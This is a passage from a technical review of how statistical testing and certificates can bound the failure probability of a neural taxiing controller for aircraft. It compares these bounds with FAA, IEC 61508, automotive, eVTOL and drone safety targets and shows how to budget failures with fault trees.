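Raising confidence takes relatively few extra runs because each safe run multiplies β, the chance of being misled, by 1 − ε. At ε = 0.01, another 230 runs cut β to a tenth of its present value, whatever that is. Lowering ε takes many more runs because the number needed is inversely proportional to ε, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. If each trial is an hour of operation, a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one aircraft.

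Four hours of taxiing can thus support the same 0.99 as the taxi certificate, but the test bounds the failure probability averaged over the starting states from which the team drew its runs, while the certificate bounds it for the worst starting state. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) rules out ordinary simulation because its guarantees hold only for fixed starting conditions.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao use a model in which a failure on one run makes a failure on the next more likely. Consider a controller that fails in 1 percent of runs, but in clusters, so that each failure has a 90 percent chance of being followed immediately by another. Under their model, it would complete 1,375 consecutive runs without failure about a quarter of the time, compared with once in a million if the runs were independent. Taxi runs could cluster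 like this if the team cuts one long taxi in dry weather into ten-second pieces and never tests in rain. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

### Four kinds of bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to tests with failures. Given k failures in n runs, the bound is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is exactly β. With no failures, it reduces to the formula above. With one failure, the team needs 1,661 runs instead of 1,375 to make the same claim. The team must fix the number of runs in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good invalidates the stated confidence.

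Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any quantity with known limits, such as the value of a certificate function after one step. This generality makes it inefficient for rare failures. Showing with confidence 1 − β that the true failure rate is at most ε above the observed rate takes ln(1/β)/(2ε²) runs. For β = 10⁻⁶, that is 69,078 runs when ε = 0.01 and about 7 × 10¹⁸ when ε = 10⁻⁹.

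Neither bound is valid if the team has used the same data to construct the certificate, since a function fitted to the data will naturally look good on them. The scenario approach deals with this case. Each sample adds a constraint to an optimisation problem, and the solver finds a function that satisfies all of them. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local optima, and the function has m adjustable parameters, then

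n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

samples are enough. With confidence 1 − β, a new sample then violates the solution's constraints with probability at most ε. Neural networks do not give convex problems, so they need a more general theory based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. For one example with four parameters, Wu and colleagues need 15,053 samples with the scenario approach. Their VC formula would require about 127,000.

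Conformal prediction gives each run a score, for example the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline. If the new run comes from the same source as the n recorded ones, the chance that its score exceeds all of theirs is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 runs that is 0.01. The guarantee has no β because it already averages over the draw of the data. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true chance of exceeding the maximum can be higher, and it is above 0.01 for about 37 percent of such sets. The method also gives its result as a distance, which helps only if it lies inside the edge of the taxiway.

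| Method | What the samples show | Samples for ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, no failures | Failure rate of a fixed system | 1,375 | 1/ε |
| Hoeffding | Average of any bounded quantity | 69,078 | 1/ε² |
| Scenario approach, 15 parameters | Chance that a new sample violates a fitted condition | 5,764 | 1/ε |
| Conformal prediction | Chance that a new score exceeds all recorded ones | 99 (average guarantee, no β) | 1/ε |

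### Sampling runs, steps or dynamics

The choice of sample matters as much as the method. If each sample is a whole run, the bound applies directly to the horizon of that run. The team needs no model and can collect the runs on the real aircraft. But 1,375 safe ten-second runs do not give a bound for a ten-minute taxi without a further argument about how short runs combine into a longer one.

If each sample is one disturbance, the errors from each step add up over the horizon. The finite-time method of Wu and colleagues assumes known dynamics and an unknown noise distribution. It looks for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and that, under every recorded disturbance, keeps at least a fixed fraction of its value from one step to the next. As long as this condition holds, a system that starts where h is positive stays there. By the scenario bound, a new disturbance breaks the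 condition with probability at most ε at every state, so the probability of staying safe for k steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.01, this gives the five-step figure of 0.9509 but falls far short of 0.99 over the taxi controller's 100 steps. Reaching 0.99 would require an ε of about 10⁻⁴. For a function with 15 coefficients and β = 10⁻⁶, that takes roughly 573,000 recorded disturbances, which the team could collect in 16 hours at ten per second. Solving the optimisation problem may be harder, because every disturbance adds a constraint. When Wu and colleagues reduced ε from 0.05 to 0.01, which requires five times as many samples, the solving time rose from 25 to 453 seconds.

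They also try a version in which the condition has to hold only on average, with an allowance τ for sampling error. In one example, the permitted rise per step was 0.0007 when the noise distribution was known and 0.0107 when they worked from data with τ = 0.01, so almost all of the larger figure was the allowance. Their proof for this version covers a single step, because the confidence applies to each state separately and a run passes through many states. Even if the proof could be extended to 100 steps, an allowance of 0.01 per step would add up to 1, the largest value a probability can have. Making τ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

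*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* avoids the build-up of sampling error for some systems. It computes a robust invariant set, a region that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance, so the error accumulates only until the system reaches this region. In one example with ε = 0.03, the system reaches the region within two steps, so the probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.97², or 0.9409, with 99.9 percent confidence. The step-by-step bound for the same system is close to zero beyond 100 steps. The method requires a known, strict limit on the disturbances. The paper also proves that if the safe set contains no such region, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state.

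When the dynamics are unknown as well, a team can sample single transitions, recording a state and the state that follows it. The one-step method of Wu and colleagues then establishes, with confidence 1 − δ over the data, that at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of remaining safe at the next step. The 15,053 samples mentioned above give α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the computation takes 0.2 seconds. The number of samples is inversely proportional to the product α₁α₂, so setting both α₁ and α₂ to 10⁻⁹ would require more than 10¹⁹ samples.

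Sampling several disturbances from each state helps tighten the bound if a simulator can return to that state. In one example, 1,000 states with one disturbance each gave a lower bound of 0.80 on the one-step safety probability for 80 percent of the states. With ten disturbances each, the bound rose to 0.96 for the same share of states.

The exempt states are a problem for longer runs. Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at each step of operation, though they accept that this does not make every trajectory safe. They measure α₁ by volume, but a controlled system spends most of its time in a small part of the safe set. For a taxiway that extends 8 m on each side of the centreline and headings up to 35 degrees from straight ahead, the states within 1 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead make up 3.6 percent of the volume, so a guarantee that exempts 5 percent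 of the volume could exempt all of them.

A third approach uses the samples to learn the dynamics and then certifies the learned model. Păsăreanu and colleagues did a simple version of this by turning TaxiNet's error counts into transition probabilities. Casablanca and colleagues use recorded transitions to estimate the expected next value of a certificate function. Their failure bound, like those from other fixed-horizon certificates, adds the permitted rise c at every step. With the unsafe level set at 1, an estimate of c that is too low by 0.0001 makes the bound over 100 steps too low by 0.01. Casablanca and colleagues add a margin to cover estimation error, so the guarantee depends on that margin being large enough.

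### The 1993 case against testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate failure rates like 10⁻⁹ per hour. One of the two, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

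They then examine ways to shorten the test. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. But the taxi controller runs at ten inputs per second, so the target requires a probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the fitted trend continued far beyond the data, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

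Systems that receive inputs infrequently can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs per second, so their tests take far longer. Computing power has since become much cheaper, and a simulator running a million times faster than real time could get through 3 billion hours in about four months. The test would then measure the failure rate in the simulator, so the simulator's accuracy would limit how well the result applies to the real system.

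Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from how faults appear. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures. By the 40th failure of a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

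They add that test results apply only to inputs like those in the test, and that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Both points apply to neural controllers. Retraining a network to fix one error can change its behaviour on other images, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again unless someone can show that the old evidence still holds.

Littlewood and Strigini consider such targets meaningful. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which they regard as a reasonable requirement. Their figures correspond to about 100 million flight hours. Even with no failures in that time, the record would support a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95 percent confidence, and it would not be complete until the aircraft were retiring.

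Later authors disagree about how useful testing is at lower levels. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that science can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He accepts that quantification will not be practical everywhere, so his conclusion doesn't overturn the 1993 argument about ultra-high levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

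### Simulating rare failures

When failures are rare, nearly all runs of an ordinary simulation end without one. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then weights them to correct the estimate. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only if a Gaussian gust exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Ordinary simulation would need about 10¹¹ runs to estimate this probability to within 10 percent. The analyst can instead draw gusts from a distribution centred on six standard deviations, so that half the runs fail, and weight each failure by the probability density of its gust under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. About 700 runs then give the same accuracy.

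Another technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare events. The analyst simulates until some runs drift 1 m from the centreline, starts many new runs from those states, keeps the ones that reach 2 m, and so on. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, give a probability of 10⁻⁹. In ideal conditions, 10,000 runs per stage estimate it to within about 9 percent.

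These savings depend on knowing how failures arise. If the analyst strengthens gusts but the controller also fails under an unusual pattern of shadows, the simulation may never produce that pattern, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. Splitting needs runs that approach failure gradually. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. A neural network that misreads one rare kind of image could fail in the same way.

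Importance sampling also requires the probability densities of the disturbances, which the analyst knows in a simulator because they are specified in its code. On a real taxiway, the analyst cannot make glare a thousand times more frequent and then calculate the exact correction. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the tails of the simulated distributions. In the gust example, if the standard deviation of real gusts is 20 percent larger than that of simulated ones, the taxiway edge is five standard deviations away instead of six. The true failure probability is then about 290 times the estimate, and more simulated runs would not reveal the error.

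## Choosing the safety target

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. For large aircraft, the assessor classifies each failure condition by its worst credible effect and reads the permitted probability off a scale. Other industries have their own scales, some of which limit failures per use instead of per hour.

### The aviation scale

The FAA circular on system design and analysis has five severity classes. All but the lowest, "no safety effect", have a probability limit.

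| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
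| Hazardous | Greatly reduced safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The terms in the fourth column are also defined in words. A remote condition may occur several times across a number of aircraft of one type. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet, and an extremely improbable one should never occur. These definitions match the numbers only roughly. In Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft and about 100 million flight hours, a condition exactly at the hazardous limit would occur about ten times. One at the major limit would occur about 1,000 times, or once per aircraft on average.

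Each limit is worded as "on the order of" 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, which allows some tolerance because engineers rarely know component failure rates precisely. The FAA accepts a factor of two for major conditions and three for hazardous and catastrophic ones, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass as extremely improbable. It may accept a larger factor in individual cases. For minor conditions, the FAA doesn't require a calculation.

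The scale applies to transport aircraft. The Cessna in the academic taxi benchmarks is smaller and falls under a different part of the American rules, so using 10⁻⁹ for the taxi controller assumes that it steers a transport aircraft.

### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the historical appendix to the FAA circular, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that 10 percent of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

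The Concorde standard stopped there. It limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions and set no number for any single one. Checking the total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which turned out to be laborious and not very practical. For its general airworthiness requirements, the British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

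10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of these accidents, or four per 10 million hours, involved aircraft systems. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they set the objective at one per 10 million hours, and dividing by 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. The two accounts reach the same target from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, so the target is best read as an order of magnitude.

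The figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption, not a count from any particular aircraft. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and still meet the target for each condition. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the circular accompanies, notes that aircraft systems are much more integrated than they were when the criteria took effect in 1970. The FAA has still kept the old numbers because aircraft designed with them and with the qualitative rules have been acceptably safe in service. It does not regard these numbers as goals for the accident rate.

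The target is therefore a budget for one failure condition, such as "the aircraft leaves the taxiway and people die". A very reliable pressurisation system does not increase that budget. All causes of the condition share it, including the brakes, the nosewheel steering and the neural controller. A controller that caused a catastrophe once per 10 million hours would use up the entire allowance for all 100 conditions, even though that is only a tenth of the overall rate of one per million.

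### Why meeting the number is not enough

No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A neural controller therefore could not be the only protection against a catastrophe, even with a certified failure probability of 10⁻¹². The computer that runs it could fail, and something else would have to contain the effect.

The FAA also counts a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same network, given the same camera image, would tend to make the same mistake. If each copy had a failure probability of 0.01, an applicant could not multiply the two probabilities and claim 10⁻⁴ for the pair.

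The exceptions are narrow. One is for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen. The FAA does not let applicants use probabilistic methods to make that case, so a certificate cannot help obtain this exemption. There is also some allowance for failures that are catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote.

The 2024 rule adds a requirement for catastrophes that take two failures, when one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. In a worked example in the circular, the probability that the hidden failure is present has to be below 1 in 1,000, and the rate of the other failure below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The combination still has to meet 10⁻⁹. Suppose the taxi controller has an independent backup that, unknown to anyone, is out of action on one flight in a thousand. The controller itself could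 then fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times the limit for the catastrophe.

The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a condition is extremely improbable, because of "the variability and uncertainty in the analytical process". It expects applicants to justify their assumptions, data and methods, which for the taxi certificate would include the noise distribution and the model used in place of the camera. Service experience can also outweigh the calculation. If an aircraft with a similar controller has already left a taxiway in service, a computed probability of 10⁻⁹ will not establish that such an event is extremely improbable.

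The number may not even apply to a neural network. The FAA provides its probabilities only for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, a description that fits hardware with a known failure rate. It deals with mistakes in complex software through the development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development process has to be. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that safety standards set no probability targets for software because it fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same output.

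They argue that learned components should have a numerical target anyway, because such components are likely to contain undiscovered faults and there are good techniques for estimating how often inputs will trigger them. In their example, a network recognises stop signs for a vehicle, and the probability that it misses a sign without a warning must be below 0.002, with 99.99 percent confidence. On a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, it would have to miss fewer than 149.

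This argument applies well to certificates, because their probabilities also depend on what the controller encounters. But researchers made the proposal, and an assessor cannot assume that a regulator will accept it.

### Industrial targets, per demand and per hour

The industrial standard IEC 61508 ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. The IEC, which publishes it, sets the targets for these levels in two tables. One covers functions that act only on rare demands, and the other covers functions that act often or continuously. PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives these ranges:

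| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, divides the two columns at one demand per year. The figures come from the current second edition of the standard. The 61508 Association expects a third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

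A probability of failure on demand makes sense when something else has to go wrong first. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation as

probability of failure on demand = tolerable hazard rate ÷ demand rate.

Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises too high once every ten years, and the owner can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shut-off valve can then be allowed to fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, which falls under SIL 3. If a function acts continuously, its failure leads to the hazard without a rare event happening first, so the standard limits its failure rate per hour.

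The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 at every level, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so their limits are nearly equivalent for a function with about one demand a year. The limits in the left column are far too loose for a function with many demands an hour.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest a way to turn an hourly limit into a requirement for a learned component. They take the formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. If L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour, the component has to give a safe output with probability

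P > 1 − L/D.

The specification has six performance classes. The most lenient, class A, allows 2.4 × 10⁻³ failures per demand. Class E, which corresponds to SIL 3, allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The formula gives this value for a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and four demands per hour.

### Cars, air taxis and drones

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, ranks hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. For level D, the strictest, its hardware metric calls for fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per operating hour that would violate a safety goal, and the limit for levels B and C is 10⁻⁷. The metric counts only random hardware failures, such as a faulty memory chip. It would not count a steering network's misreading of a clear image, so an engineer cannot compare a certified failure probability for the network with this target.

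The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) sets separate requirements for aircraft that take off and land vertically, with up to nine passenger seats and a take-off mass of up to 5,700 kg. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas must be in Category Enhanced, which requires that they can continue to a safe landing after a failure. The others may be in Category Basic, which requires only a controlled emergency landing.

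The special condition requires, in the same terms as the American rule, that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The condition contains no numbers, but Vincent gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures in Category Enhanced. EASA, quoted in Urban Air Mobility News, explains that it assigns this category the strictest objectives regardless of the number of occupants, because these flights carry the highest risk to people on the ground or to paying passengers.

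The lightning guidance in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) gives a second set of catastrophic objectives, which apply to the whole aircraft. They are 10⁻⁶ per hour for Category Basic aircraft with at most one passenger seat, 10⁻⁷ for two to six seats, and 10⁻⁸ for seven to nine seats and for all of Category Enhanced. A total of 10⁻⁸ is compatible with 10⁻⁹ per condition if an aircraft of this size has about ten catastrophic conditions. An assessor who used 10⁻⁸ as the limit for one condition would be ten times too lenient.

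Many drone operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. In version 2.5, from 2024, the operator rates the risk on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, rates the risk of hitting other aircraft, and combines the two into a level from I to VI. The underlying aim is at most about one death on the ground per million flight hours. The tolerable rate of losing control falls by a factor of ten with each level, from about one loss per ten flight hours at level I to one per million at level VI. A drone over empty fields is allowed to lose control fairly often because it will seldom hit anyone. In practice, operators mostly show that they meet a level by satisfying a list of safety objectives rather than by proving the rate.

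### A target for the taxi controller

The table compares these targets with the taxi certificate, which allows a failure probability of 0.01 per ten-second run.

| Target | Allowed failures | Counted per | Comparison with 0.01 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial SIL 1, rare demands | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Demand | Within the range if one run answers one demand |
| Protective sensor, class A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | Demand | About 4 times too high |
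| Stop-sign recogniser (research example) | 2 × 10⁻³ | Stop sign | 5 times too high if one run counts as one sign |
| Drone, level II | About 10⁻² | Flight hour | Same number, but an hour holds 360 runs |
| Industrial SIL 4, rare demands | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Demand | At least 100 times too high |
| Large aircraft, major | 10⁻⁵ | Flight hour | 1,000 times too high before conversion |
| Large aircraft, hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Flight hour | 100,000 times too high before conversion |
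| Large aircraft, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Flight hour | 10 million times too high before conversion, and ruled out for a single failure |

The per-demand targets are the closest to certified failure probabilities, partly because they are lenient and partly because a demand resembles an episode. Each has a beginning and an end, and the probability covers everything in between. Badings and colleagues certified a success probability of 0.999999 for small systems with bounded noise. The corresponding failure probability, one in a million, would be low enough for the per-demand SIL 4 target.

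The taxi controller steers all the time, and a wrong command moves the aircraft immediately, without any earlier fault, so it would be a mistake to treat each ten-second run as a demand and claim SIL 1. Even if each run did count as a demand, there would be 360 of them in every hour of taxiing, while the lenient column is for functions with at most one a year. With the highest hourly rate that SIL 1 allows, 10⁻⁵, the formula from Morikawa and Matsubara permits a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per run, and the certified 0.01 is 360,000 times higher.

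A per-demand target would suit a system in which a conventional controller did the steering and the network took over only to stop the aircraft after a fault. Each takeover would then be a demand. A ten-second certificate could directly support a claim that the network met the target if its starting set included every state in which a takeover might happen and ten seconds were enough to stop.

Continuous steering calls for the hourly aviation scale, but the FAA applies the limit per flight here because the failure can occur only while the aircraft is taxiing. The limit for a catastrophic excursion is therefore about 10⁻⁹ per flight. If the worst credible result is a major failure condition, the limit is 10,000 times higher, at 10⁻⁵. The severity class can thus change the target by more than most improvements to a proof would change the certified figure.

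## Matching the unsafe set to a hazard and giving the controller its share of the budget

An unsafe set is a region of a model's state space, whereas a failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people. The taxi model does not include the factors that affect whether one leads to the other, such as the ground beside the taxiway and whether anyone brakes in time.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, trace the chain from cause to harm for an autonomous taxiing function that uses a neural network to estimate position. Events such as a controller malfunction or obscured centreline markings can lead to the aircraft exceeding its allowed distance from the centreline, which they call the hazard. The harm is a lateral runway overrun, which emergency braking can still prevent after the hazard has occurred. If the unsafe set begins at the allowed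 distance, its certificate bounds the probability of the hazard, and a further calculation is needed to get the probability of an overrun.

### Working back from the harm

Engineers identify the possible harms early in the design, in a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and ask what happens if each one stops or goes wrong. The FAA expects them to consider the effects on the aircraft, the crew, the other occupants and people nearby, and anything that could make those effects worse or milder. They also have to consider combinations, because failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

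The taxi controller's function is to keep the aircraft on the centreline, and it can fail by giving no steering command or a wrong one. The assessor finds the worst credible effect of each failure, assigns that effect a severity class, and then works out which model states lead to it. Those states make up the unsafe set. An assessor who starts from the verifiers' set instead may classify a boundary that the verifiers chose for convenience.

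Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) carry out such an assessment in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, for a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. They assess each failure in every phase of flight, with a separate entry wherever the severity differs. They class incorrect lateral steering during landing as catastrophic, whereas Denney and Pai put a lateral overrun at a taxiing speed of 25 knots in the second-lowest of five severity classes. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Paul and colleagues assumed the highest criticality to have a demanding test case.

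Speed could still explain much of such a difference. With a heading error of 5 degrees, an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s takes about 18 seconds to drift 8 m sideways. At 50 m/s it takes less than 2 seconds, so the same unsafe set could belong to different severity classes at different speeds. The academic taxi model has a fixed speed, and a certificate for 5 m/s would not cover a landing.

Systems theoretic process analysis is another way to derive forbidden states from harms. Analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists hazards for a neural flight controller, including flying too close to another aircraft and losing control. A minimum distance translates directly into an unsafe set, but analysts have to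 define "losing control" in terms of speeds and angles before they can translate it.

### Three sets for the taxi controller

The taxi controller needs at least three unsafe sets. The severity classes below are illustrative, since the real ones depend on the aircraft and airport.

| Unsafe set | Worst credible effect | Severity class | Limit per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 m from the centreline | The crew has to correct the steering | Minor | 10⁻³ |
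| A wheel beyond the paved edge | Damaged landing gear, possible injuries | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Contact with an obstacle, or entry to an active runway | Collision with several deaths | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

The 1.5 m limit is Boeing's tracking requirement from *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Asaadi and colleagues similarly treat following the centreline as a functional objective and avoiding excursions as a safety goal.

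An aircraft that veers off enters these sets in order, so a bound on the probability of entering a larger set also holds for the smaller ones inside it. If the controller keeps the aircraft within 1.5 m with probability at least 0.999, it keeps it on the pavement with at least that probability. But this guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 0.001, which is 100 times the major limit and a million times the catastrophic one, so each set needs its own certificate.

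Drawing the unsafe set too wide makes the target needlessly strict. Suppose an assessor applies the catastrophic limit to the 1.5 m boundary, and the aircraft's distance from the line is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The probability that the aircraft is outside the boundary at any given moment is then about 0.003. No improvement to the proof could bring the certified figure down to 10⁻⁹, because the aircraft does drift that far. The team would have to redesign the controller, even though the aircraft may never come near the edge.

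Drawing the unsafe set too narrow is more dangerous, because the certified failure probability can be very low while real hazards remain outside the set. Suppose p is the position of the aircraft's centre, the pavement ends 8 m from the line, and the wheels are 3 m to either side of the centre. A wheel is then on the grass once p passes 5 m, but an unsafe set that begins at p = 8 m leaves out the positions between 5 m and 8 m. The wings extend further than the wheels, so a wingtip could strike a parked aircraft while every wheel is on the pavement.

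An aircraft can also enter an active runway while following the centreline perfectly, if it fails to stop at the holding line. A set defined only by p and θ cannot describe this hazard, so the verifiers would have to add distance along the taxiway as a third state variable. Covering one kilometre in steps of 1 m would increase the grid from 560,000 cells to 560 million. Even then, the certificate would cover only wrong commands, and the loss of all steering commands would need a separate analysis.

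One certificate function could in principle cover several sets, with V at least 100 at the pavement edge and far higher at the obstacles. The condition on its expected value would then also have to hold on the grass, where the tyres grip differently and the camera may no longer detect a centreline. If the model is valid only on the pavement, the certificate cannot extend past the edge, and the assessor needs other evidence about what happens beyond it.

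### From leaving the set to harm

The usual way to extend the calculation is to multiply:

probability of harm = probability of entering the unsafe set × probability of harm once the aircraft has entered it.

If one excursion in 1,000 ended in a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per flight would allow 10⁻⁶ excursions per flight. The probability that an excursion ends in a catastrophe needs its own evidence because it can greatly relax the requirement on the controller.

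Denney and Pai show how sensitive the result is to this factor. Their illustrative figures for low-visibility taxiing on a wet runway at dusk give a baseline overrun probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the operator, to save time on the runway, lets the aircraft stray further before the neural position estimate is switched off, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. If the operator also delays emergency braking, so that it works only 96 percent of the time, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the overrun probability is the product above, the aircraft exceeds its allowed distance in about 0.6 percent of these taxi operations, and before the delay, braking failed in about 0.4 percent of those cases. The tenfold increase comes entirely from the braking, so a certificate for the controller would not have changed.

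The second factor must also reflect the conditions in which excursions happen. Suppose braking fails once in 1,000 attempts on dry pavement and once in 20 on wet, and a tenth of taxiing is on wet pavement. The average failure probability is then 0.6 percent. But if nine in ten excursions happen on wet pavement, braking fails in 4.5 percent of excursions, nearly eight times the average.

The FAA restricts what an applicant may put into this factor. It does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so an applicant cannot multiply by a 1 percent chance that the pilot brakes too late. Specialists instead judge whether the crew would recognise the problem and have time to act. If so, the analysis can assume that the crew succeeds, and if not, the design has to change. For weather the aircraft is designed to handle, the applicant should usually assume a probability of 1. The circular lists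 some accepted values for rarer conditions, such as 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing. The applicant has to support other values with statistically valid data or service experience, and has to account for any dependence between the condition and the failure.

### Dividing the allowance with a fault tree

All causes of a failure condition share one limit, so engineers divide that limit among the causes with a fault tree, a diagram that branches down from the failure condition to the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities add. If the events must all happen together, they are joined by an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply as long as the events are independent.

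Suppose the taxi team allows 10⁻⁵ per flight for a wheel leaving the pavement and divides it as follows:

- steering hardware, 3 × 10⁻⁶
- brakes, 2 × 10⁻⁶
- camera and computer, 2 × 10⁻⁶
- neural controller, 2 × 10⁻⁶
- reserve for causes nobody has thought of, 1 × 10⁻⁶

The controller's failure budget is then 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. The certified failure probability of 0.01 is 5,000 times higher, and it covers only ten seconds of the taxi. The team could move some of the brakes' budget to the controller, but even the whole 10⁻⁵ would give it only five times as much. Adding a backup system could help far more if the hazard then occurred only when both systems failed (an AND gate in the fault tree).

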